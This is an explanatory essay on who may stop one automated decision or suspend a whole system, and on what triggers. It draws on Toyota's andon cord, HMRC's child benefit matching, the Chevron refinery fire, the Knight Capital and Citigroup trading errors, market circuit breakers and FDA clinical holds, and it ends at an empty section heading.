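# Stopping one automated decision or suspending the whole system: who may do it, and on what triggers

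## Two kinds of stop and what each can correct

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human judgement in each case. It may be a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI agent, and the decision may concern a benefit payment, a share order, a hospital alert or the path of a car. An organisation that runs such a system needs the power to stop a single decision and the power to stop whatever produces the decisions. The two powers correct different errors, and their drawbacks differ greatly in size.

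Toyota's assembly lines use one cord for both kinds of stop. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's account. A worker who notices something abnormal pulls a rope above the line or pushes a button, and a numbered lamp lights up on a signboard to call the supervisor to the station. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job. If the problem stays unsolved within that work cycle, the conveyor stops there, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, which teaches Toyota's methods. Another Lean Blog post (2026), drawing on Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, puts the time available at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. Most pulls end with a team leader fixing the problem in that time and pulling the cord again, so that the line never stops.

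A *case-level hold* stops one decision, order, payment, session or vehicle while the system goes on handling all the others. A *process-level suspension* stops the model, rule or integration, so that it makes no further decisions of that kind. An integration is a connection through which one system sends data or commands to another, and engineers can cut it without shutting down either system. For its first few seconds, Toyota's signal is close to a hold, because it concerns one job at one station and everyone else keeps working. At the fixed position, it becomes a suspension of the whole line. Toyota set that point in advance, so nobody has to argue for the larger stop in the moment.

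### What a stop rule has to settle

Anyone writing a rule for either kind of stop has to settle five things, including stop authority and the trigger. *Stop authority* is the recognised right of a named person, office or automatic control to order the stop. The *trigger* is the evidence or measured value that permits or requires the stop under a rule written beforehand. Toyota has a loose trigger for the signal (a worker thinks something is wrong) and a strict one for the halt (the problem is still there at the fixed position). The loose trigger does little damage because a *false alarm*, a stop triggered although the system was working as intended, usually ends before the line has halted.

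The *scope* of a stop is the set of cases, users, places, versions or legal provisions it covers. The *fallback* is what happens to the affected cases while the stop lasts. Staff may handle them by hand, payments may continue, or engineers may carry out a *rollback*, which replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one known to work. *Restart conditions* specify what someone must show, and to whom, before the system may run again.

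A *kill switch* is a technical control that disables a system or feature at once, but it does not determine who may use it or on what evidence. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) develops a theory to address that gap. He treats stopping as a legal and institutional practice with four dimensions, and applies them to some 1,400 AI incidents and forty legal and policy instruments. Technical affordances are the forms of interruption that are physically possible. Interruption authority concerns who may stop what. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop, and epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one.

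Authority and trigger carry over unchanged into the list of five. Technical means come under scope, because a stop can be no narrower than the available controls allow. Standing bears on both authority and trigger, since a rule that accepts a claimant's complaint as evidence gives claimants standing, even if only an official may act on it. The list of five adds the fallback and the restart conditions. Perez discusses both, and complains that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening, but he keeps them outside the four dimensions, which describe how a stop comes about. A person whose case is stuck in a stopped system may care less about who ordered the stop than about what happens to the case in the meantime, so a stop rule is incomplete unless it covers this.

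### The direction of a hold

What a hold freezes determines who bears the risk. Suppose a system flags a family as no longer entitled to a benefit. If the agency freezes the cut, the family keeps receiving money while an official checks the case, and the agency risks some overpayment. If the agency freezes the payment instead, it avoids that risk, but the family goes without during the check and may lose money it is entitled to.

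In August 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began comparing child benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. When the match suggested that a family had left for good, HMRC stopped the payments first and made inquiries afterwards. BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* describes one cause of the errors. Some families had flown out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and driven across a border that has no routine passport checks, so the data showed a departure but no return. The Independent reported that one woman lost her payments after spending five days in France following her husband's death there. HMRC apologised but maintained that it had been right to stop the money in "the majority" of cases.

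Its remedy was to turn the hold round. An HMRC statement on Revenuebenefits' *HMRC* (2025) page of 6 November promised to stop no payment before asking the recipient, who would have a month to reply. The matching programme could go on flagging families as before. But a wrong flag now led to a letter and not to a missing payment, and the price was up to an extra month of benefit for people who really had emigrated. (HMRC spoke of "suspending" payments. In the terms used here each of these was a hold on one family's money, and the programme behind them ran on.)

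### When a suspension costs less than holds

How much a hold harms the person whose decision is stopped depends on the hold's direction. The hold does not help people who never object, and for them the pattern of errors matters more than the number. The following example is invented.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a week. In 9,500 of them, it makes about 100 errors with no common cause, such as a misread document or a mistyped date. The other 500 decisions concern one group, say people who have recently moved house, and a faulty rule makes all 500 wrong. One in five of the people wronged objects. Each objection puts that person's decision on hold, and the decision is corrected before it does any harm.

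Holds then correct the decisions for 20 of the 100 people with scattered errors and 100 of the 500 in the group. That leaves 400 people in the group with a wrong decision, and the following week the rule produces another 500 wrong decisions. After ten weeks, 4,000 wrong decisions in the group remain uncorrected. More diligent reviewers would not help much, because a hold affects one decision and leaves the rule that produced it in place. The *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that reviewers overturn, is misleading on its own. It would be 100% in this group, so a caseworker who saw only her own files might think the safeguard works.

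A suspension would end the group's trouble in a day, but it delays correct decisions along with wrong ones. Whether that is worth it depends on four quantities. Let *e* be the error rate, *a* the share of errors that holds catch, *H* the harm of one uncorrected error and *D* the cost of delaying one decision. If the system makes *N* decisions in a week and keeps running, the harm that holds fail to prevent is

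N × e × (1 − a) × H.

If the organisation suspends the system, it delays all *N* decisions, at a cost of N × D. Suspension is the cheaper course when the harm exceeds that cost. Dividing both sides by N × H gives the break-even condition:

**e(1 − a) > D/H**

If an uncorrected error does fifty times as much harm as a delay, D/H = 0.02. With *a* = 0.2, the condition becomes e > 0.02/0.8, so suspension is the better choice above an error rate of 2.5%. If an easier objection procedure raised *a* to 0.8, the threshold would rise to 10%. Good holds can therefore justify keeping a mediocre system running, provided that the wronged people find out and object.

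The formula overstates the case for suspension in at least two ways. First, it assumes that the fallback gets every delayed case right. If the fallback leaves a share *f* of cases wrong, the left side shrinks to e(1 − a) − f, and with *f* at 1% the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 3.75%. Second, it assumes that stopping is harmless, which is false for some systems. Perez gives the process plant as the standard case, because a refinery or reactor holds material under heat and pressure, and cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Where stopping causes one-off harm of this sort, the harm avoided over the whole suspension must outweigh it as well as the harm from delay. *D* can also grow as the delay lengthens. A week's delay to a benefit claim is a nuisance, but a three-month delay may mean an eviction, so a suspension that was justified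 at the start can stop being justified if the repair takes too long.

Even with these caveats, the condition says something useful about scope. The invented system makes 600 errors in 10,000 decisions, a rate of 6%, which is well above 2.5%. Suspending all of it would beat leaving it alone. It would still be the wrong choice, as a comparison of weekly costs shows, with everything counted in units of *H*:

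| Course of action | Decisions delayed | Cost of delay | Errors left uncorrected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds only | none beyond the objectors' own cases | about 0 | 480 | 480 |
| Suspend the faulty rule, keep holds elsewhere | 500 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Suspend the whole system | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The 6% average combines two very different error rates. Inside the group the rate is 100%, so suspension is plainly right. Outside it the rate is about 1.05%, and holds reduce the uncorrected part to 0.84%, which is below the 2% at which the delay would be justified. The organisation should therefore test each rule or group separately, and suspend only those whose uncorrected error rate is high enough to justify the delay.

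Averages can also mislead in the other direction. If the same 500 people were in a system that makes 100,000 decisions a week, and 1% of the other decisions were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 1.5%. A system-wide trigger set at 2.5% would never fire, and the rule would keep producing wrong decisions for everyone it applied to.

An organisation can use the narrow stop only if someone has built it. In the example, an organisation whose engineers can disable a single rule faces a loss of 90, while one that can only stop the entire system must choose between losses of 200 and 480.

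### Who may pull the cord

At Toyota, a mistaken pull of the cord means only a short walk for a team leader, so the company can grant the right to pull it widely. According to Toyota UK's *Andon* page, as a reader there quotes it, every member of staff may stop the line if they perceive a threat to quality. People who have this right don't necessarily use it. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) reports BBC figures from that year showing that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice. The blog attributes Ford's figure to fear and mistrust. Two figures aren't enough to establish that, since the plants may have differed in other ways, but the explanation is plausible because pulling the cord lights a lamp showing the worker's station number, whereas a missed defect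 turns up later and somewhere else.

People can fail to use a stop button even when they have no superior to fear. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later.

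At oil refineries, people who see a danger can be reluctant to stop work, and a shutdown is itself dangerous. On 6 August 2012, a leaking pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, ruptured and caught fire. The fire endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015). Chevron already had a policy that let anyone stop unsafe work. The board's full investigation, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), found that several people were uneasy as crews stripped insulation from the leaking pipe while the unit was still running. Some recommended a shutdown but did not formally invoke their authority, leaving the decision to the managers on the spot. One employee told investigators that he did not want to "take any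 flack for stopping the job myself".

California rewrote its safety rules for refineries in response, as the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains. The stop-work clause, in the text that the California Department of Industrial Relations publishes, separates powers that Chevron's policy had lumped together:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
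- Any employee may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that a process be shut down, partially or completely, because of a process safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

Refusing a task resembles a hold, since it stops one job while the plant keeps running. Shutting down the unit is a suspension, and the clause reserves it for someone trained to do it safely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked for more: it wanted workers themselves to have the authority to stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in. California's division seems defensible because an abrupt shutdown can cause harm, but it means that the person who sees a hazard may not have the authority to shut down the unit. The clause partly addresses this by requiring the employer to document every shutdown and every recommendation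 to shut down. An operator can still reject a recommendation, but the employer cannot later claim that nobody made one. California has since proposed amendments to the rule, with a public hearing dated 15 January 2026; an advisory-committee draft by the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board does not change the stop-work clause.

The clause is weaker on the trigger. It allows a stop for "a process safety hazard" but specifies no reading or event at which the operator must act, so one person still has to decide under pressure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered this the basic flaw of stop-work authority in general, because that person has to contradict a group, and perhaps a supervisor, during an emergency. The board preferred shutdown criteria written in advance, so that the people at the scene would only have to check whether the event met them. After the fire,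 Chevron drew up a protocol to help its staff decide what to do about a leaking pipe.

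## Securities markets: blocked orders, paused shares and disabled trading systems

Many of the stops in securities markets have numerical triggers set in advance. This is partly because a faulty trading program can send hundreds of orders in a second, so a stop that depends on someone's judgment in the moment will come too late. The stops range from a check on one order to a halt of the entire market, and different bodies operate them.

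### From one order to the whole market

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to reject any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders outside set price or size limits and orders that look like duplicates.

According to SEC staff in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker sets the limits that block orders using its business judgement, but it should be able to show why it chose a limit and must keep checking that the limit still fits. The staff rejected a shortcut known as "chase and cancel", in which the broker lets a bad order through and immediately sends a cancellation. After a limit has blocked an order, the broker, but not the customer, may raise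 the limit if the broker's supervisory procedures allow this and it records the reasons.

Many trading systems have two versions of this check, both of which are case-level holds. A hard block cancels the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss.

Blocking one order can do damage when the order belongs to a pair. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator that supervises Citigroup's London trading firm, describes a case from May 2018 in its *Final Notice* (2024) on the firm. A client was moving its shares to Citigroup from another bank, and Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares at the same closing price so that the trades cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and got 2,000,000 shares into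 the closing auction, but they noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. Without the matching sale, the purchase drove up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked as intended on each order, but Citigroup's monitoring screen did not show that the two were linked.

US exchanges pause trading in individual shares under a joint plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. They calculate each share's average price over the preceding five minutes and set a band around it. The band is 5% either way for the larger shares and 10% for most others, with wider bands for cheap shares. No trade may take place outside the band. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower edge, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper edge, the share enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to clear the orders at the edge. If they don't,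 the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges, then reopens trading with an auction.

The market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 index falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, unless either comes in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% at any time during the trading day ends trading for the day. In March 2020, the 7% threshold triggered halts on four days.

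Pausing one share stops everyone from trading it, but a malfunctioning firm can still trade every other share, so the firm itself has to be cut off. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading (the MiFID II directive and its technical standard RTS 6) therefore require a "kill functionality", with which a firm can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. The *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, summarises these requirements in an annex. Compliance staff must be in contact with the people who can use the control. The summary gives no numerical threshold for using it, so the firm has to set its own. The control does not reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it may be left holding shares it never wanted.

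The American rule does not explicitly require such a control. It requires brokers to reject bad orders one at a time, and adds a general duty to have "reasonably designed" controls and procedures. The SEC worked out what that general duty meant for a whole system after Knight Capital lost a large sum in one morning.

### Knight Capital: no rule for disconnecting

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a programme for retail investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to open on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

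The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had included a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function would send orders without stopping if anything activated it. In late July 2012 a technician copying the new code to SMARS's eight servers missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and none did.

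The first evidence of a problem was a set of 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight's staff from about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The e-mails named SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight had no rule that tied the e-mails to a person or an action, so they did not serve as a trigger.

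When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept buying and selling for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares. It lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

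Knight checked individual orders, mostly before they reached SMARS. Those checks could not catch the fault because the customers' orders were genuine. The fault was a mismatch between the orders entering the router and the orders leaving it, and the SEC gave a comparison of the two as an example of a control Knight lacked. Such a control would probably have caused few false alarms, since a router that has bought 1,000 shares for a 1,000-share order should not buy more. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

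A limit on Knight's own holdings would have served as a cruder trigger. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control. Knight's long and short positions together came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over the 45 minutes, the account passed its limit in about one second. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was causing the problem. An automatic stop could have blocked all of the firm's orders before anyone identified the source. Knight already had a similar shutdown for one trading group, which automatically stopped certain strategies when they breached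 profit and loss limits.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. One attempted fix was to roll back the new code on the seven servers where it was working. This left the old Power Peg code in place, and incoming orders began to activate it on those servers as well. The earlier version had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. By 1 August customers' orders did carry it, so the restored version was no longer known to work.

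What the team lacked, in the SEC's view, was clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The break-even condition from the first section shows how easy that decision should have been. SMARS handled about 1% or more of US share trading, so disconnecting it would have delayed a lot of customers. But the delay would have had to cost around $10 million a minute before it was the worse choice. A rule such as "disconnect if the cause is still unknown after two minutes" would have capped the loss at a small fraction of what it was. (The two minutes are an illustration; the SEC named no figure.)

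Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

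### Citigroup: a hold that the trader could dismiss

Citigroup in London had many controls that could block a mistaken order when a trader made a typing error on 2 May 2022. According to the FCA, the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

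The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus one, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected apart from the sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. It offered two choices, to cancel everything or to override the soft warnings. The trader chose to override, without reading the list. A second box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders then passed to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, which began selling them in slices. The FCA's figures show how much each set of controls removed:

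| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn | 291 | $196bn |
| Soft warnings, overridden | 0 | $0 | 291 | $196bn |
| Orders that CitiSmart did not accept | 7 | $7bn | 284 | $189bn |
| Orders that CitiSmart suspended while selling | 242 | $163bn | 42 | $24.6bn |

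(The FCA's figures in the last row do not subtract exactly.) By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but about 24 times the intended sale. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The automatic controls removed most of the mistaken basket, but the soft warnings removed none of it. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 711 messages, of which 65 were hard blocks and the other 646 were soft warnings that the trader could dismiss with one click. A soft warning works only if the person who made the mistake then notices it. This trader believed that the basket was worth $58 million and had just seen a number that seemed to confirm it, and someone in that position will naturally treat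 a long list of warnings as a nuisance.

Frequent warnings make traders more likely to dismiss a serious one. In an incident in November 2020, another Citigroup trader had closed the same kind of warning box, and explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Suppose, for illustration, that a trader sees ten such boxes a day and that one in 5,000 signals a serious error. A trader who always clicks "override" would then be right for about two years on average before letting a serious error through. In that time the trader would have little reason to get into the habit of reading the box, which looks the same when the error is serious.

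The most relevant soft warning, meant to appear when a basket exceeded $100 million, also failed for a technical reason. It did appear, at the bottom of the list, but without the data feed the system could not calculate the basket's total value. The message instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the value of the whole basket). A safer design would have blocked the basket when its value was missing.

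Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. London instead had a hard block of $2 billion on each order within a basket, so hundreds of smaller orders could pass together. According to the FCA, a block on the total would have cancelled the whole basket, as would a limit of 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. London applied that limit to orders going straight to an exchange but not to those going through CitiSmart.

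A hard block is useful even if it can be lifted, because somebody other than the trader must agree to lift it and, under the American staff guidance, record why. It loses this advantage when traders can change the limit themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another Citigroup desk made about 985 changes to a blocking limit on the size of electronic quotes, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the traders did not know they needed approval.

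Limits also become outdated. In March 2020, Citigroup loosened a control in CitiSmart that suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved a set distance. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders. The looser setting may well have been sensible during the pandemic's market turmoil, when ordinary price swings would have caused many false alarms at 5%, but Citigroup set no expiry date or even a review date for it.

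### Monitors who did not stop the sale

Citigroup had two teams monitoring for problems in real time, and neither stopped the sale. The desk that normally monitored the firm's own orders was on scheduled leave and had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket. CitiSmart sent the covering desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds, but the desk did not escalate them. According to the FCA, the desk's staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause.

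The system the second team used filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the first desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no answer and followed up four hours later. The trader found the error alone, after a risk screen at 9:07 showed a large and growing short position instead of a long one. Cancelling the basket took several attempts and more than three minutes.

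The suspended orders should themselves have been a trigger for stopping the whole basket. A single suspension may reflect a volatile share price, but when a system suspends 242 orders from one basket within minutes, the basket is more likely to be wrong. A rule could have cancelled the entire basket after, say, the twentieth suspension. Citigroup's controls judged each order separately, so 42 orders that had tripped no control remained available for sale.

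A year earlier Citigroup had come closer to repeating Knight's accident. In January 2021, it asked its engineers to switch off a check in its order router that duplicated one elsewhere. Because of a software bug, this also disabled three other controls, including the one that catches repeated orders. In May 2021 the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange discovered the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because it relied on notifications from the control that the bug had disabled. An IT team got approval from the responsible desk and cancelled the parent order, which ended the stream by 2:45. The Prudential Regulation Authority records that the router had by then generated 1,066,493 orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate. The stop was simple and affected only one order, but it depended on the exchange noticing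 the problem.

Citigroup's internal auditors had also warned about the soft blocks before the incident. They reported in August 2020 that nobody in the European business was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate, and that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. The firm fixed the specific gaps within eleven days of the incident by adding the $4 billion block on baskets, cutting the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returning the price threshold to 5%. In May 2024 the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

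### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

Knight and Citigroup had too few effective stops, whereas the many pauses in individual American shares and funds on 24 August 2015 may have made matters worse. Shares had fallen sharply in Asia. Before trading opened in New York, the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 was more than 5% below its previous close, and the main futures contract on the index had fallen to its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The index never fell far enough to trigger the market-wide halt.

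The Limit Up-Limit Down pauses did trigger repeatedly. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a collection of shares and themselves trade like a share. The other four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts. The affected products averaged about three halts each, or some 16 minutes without trading if every pause lasted the minimum five.

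The funds were vulnerable because their prices depend on the prices of the shares they hold. A professional trader will normally buy a fund when it becomes cheaper than those shares, which keeps the two prices in line. But the trader must know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning, nearly half of the securities held by the funds did not begin trading on the NYSE at the opening, because safeguards against a sell-off delayed them. Without those prices, buying a fund was risky. Buyers withdrew, the fund's price fell to the edge of its band, and trading in the fund was paused. Delayed openings in some shares could therefore help cause pauses in the funds that held them.

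Missing prices cannot have been the whole cause, because InvestmentNews also reports that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index was extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on schedule. Economists at the SEC examined 1,569 exchange-traded funds, of which 302 had pauses, and found that neither a fund's size nor its usual trading volume, volatility or liquidity predicted which funds were paused. In a group of 20 similar funds, a model based on turnover, correlation with the S&P 500, sudden jumps in volume and drops in liquidity perfectly separated the paused from the unpaused, but a perfect fit is weak evidence with four variables and only 20 funds.

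Commentators also disagreed about what the staff had shown. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that the SEC's study blamed market opening processes and trading rules. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, described its conclusions as purely factual, with no policy recommendations. The figures show that the pauses clustered and recurred. It is plausible that the pauses deepened the fall, but this can't be tested by comparison with the same morning without them.

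The best-supported complaint was about how trading restarted after a pause. ICI, the trade association of American investment funds, pointed out that the rules did not require exchanges to follow a common procedure for reopening a paused security, and thought this might have added to the volatility. The reopening auctions on the NYSE's exchange for funds also had "collars", limits on how far the reopening price could be from a reference price. For example, if a fund last traded at $100 and its collar allows a reopening no lower than $90, but buyers will pay only $80, the auction cannot match them with sellers. Trading then resumes with the sell orders still waiting, the price drops to the edge of the new band, and another pause begins.

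According to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*, the exchange responded with an initial assessment of what it and the wider industry could improve, for which the consultancy McKinsey interviewed brokers and other market participants. A later amendment to the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, approved in 2017, barred other exchanges from resuming trading in a paused share before its main exchange had reopened it. A pause now lasts until the auction produces a price, whereas before it could end when its time was up, even if buyers and sellers were still far apart. An investor who wants to sell may therefore have to wait well beyond five minutes.

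## Medicine: stopping rules in clinical trials and a paused sepsis model

Harm from a drug may take months to detect, whereas a faulty trading program can be spotted within minutes. The first sign of harm is usually a few ill people in a group where some would have fallen ill anyway, so medical researchers have had to work out how much evidence justifies stopping a trial. A clinical trial is not software, but it resembles an automated decision system in that a random draw and fixed rules, rather than a doctor's judgement, determine which treatment each patient gets.

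### One patient's dose and the whole trial

Researchers write a trial's stopping rules into its protocol before the first patient enrols. These include criteria for a case-level hold, which means withholding the drug from one patient. A doctor might have to stop the doses if, for example, the patient's liver enzymes rise above eight times the upper limit of normal. The patient normally keeps coming to check-ups, because the drug would look safer than it is if the people it had harmed dropped out of the data.

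Stopping the trial has separate rules. The international standard for trials, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes as the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), has one heading for stopping a participant's treatment and another for suspending a trial or ending it early.

A doctor who withholds a patient's doses has too little information to judge whether the whole trial should stop. In a blinded trial, neither doctor nor patient knows who is getting the drug and who is getting the comparison treatment, often a placebo. If 50 hospitals each stopped the doses of two patients, no hospital would learn much from its own cases. If 90 of those 100 patients were in the drug group, that would be a serious warning about the drug's safety, but only someone with all the records and the list of treatment assignments could see it.

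### A committee that sees what the sponsor does not

Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the accumulating results at intervals. The trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, appoints them. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) traces the idea of a formal committee to a 1967 report for the National Institutes of Health. The concern in that report was that people closely involved in a trial might not judge worrying interim results objectively.

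The FDA recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or major illness. It requires one only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, and considers one unnecessary for most trials, since committees add expense and complexity. A short trial may end before a committee can act, so the FDA suggests scheduling pauses, which need no trigger, to let the committee review the data before the next group enrols.

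Keeping the interim comparison from the sponsor protects the result. For example, halfway through a trial, another study suggests that drugs of this type work best in people under 60, and the sponsor wants to change who may enrol. A sponsor that has seen the interim results may be choosing the group in which its drug happens to be ahead. If only the committee has seen them, the sponsor can make the change without that suspicion. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, point to trials where confidentiality is harder to maintain because the interim data could already supply the evidence a regulator needs to approve the drug.

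The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial, according to the international standard's definition as reproduced on ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)* page. It does not order a stop itself. The FDA kept this division in draft guidance of February 2024, according to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024). California's refinery rule also separates recommending a shutdown from ordering one, but there the person who gives the order is trained to shut the unit down safely. In a trial, the sponsor decides because it is responsible for the trial. It is important that somebody else can also order a stop, because the sponsor may have a lot of money at stake in the drug and outsiders can't easily check its decision against data that only the committee has seen.

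### Clinical holds

In the United States, that somebody is the FDA. A *clinical hold* is an order from the agency to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. (In spite of the name, it is a process-level suspension in the terms used here, since it affects everyone in the trial.) The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the rules in section 312.42 of title 21. For most trials, the main grounds are:

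- Participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The doctors running the trial lack the necessary training and experience.
- The brochure that informs those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks.
- In a later-stage trial (phase 2 or 3), the design is clearly unable to meet the trial's stated aims.

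None of these grounds includes a numerical threshold. The FDA must judge what risk is unreasonable, and it would presumably accept risks in a phase 1 trial of a last-resort cancer drug that would lead it to stop a trial of a hay fever tablet.

A hold may be complete or partial, according to separate FDA guidance on responding to holds. A partial hold can, for example, stop the highest dose while patients on lower doses continue. When a hold covers an ongoing trial, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants. Those already taking it should stop unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their safety. The exception matters because some patients would be worse off without the drug, and suddenly withdrawing a medicine can itself do harm.

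Before ordering a hold, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The director of the responsible FDA division, or someone acting for the director, may give the order by telephone. The FDA must explain the order in writing within 30 days. To restart the trial, the sponsor has to correct the deficiencies or otherwise satisfy the agency that the trial can proceed. Once the sponsor has sent a complete response, the FDA has 30 calendar days to reply in writing, with reasons.

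If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped until the agency says otherwise. A new application, by contrast, takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a hold. The difference seems sensible, since somebody has already found a reason for concern about a suspended trial, but a slow reply leaves the sponsor and any patients hoping for the drug waiting.

If all trials under an application remain on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and may terminate it after five years of inactivity. If there is an immediate and substantial danger, the head of the FDA's drug or biologics centre can terminate the application at once and offer the sponsor a hearing afterwards.

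### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

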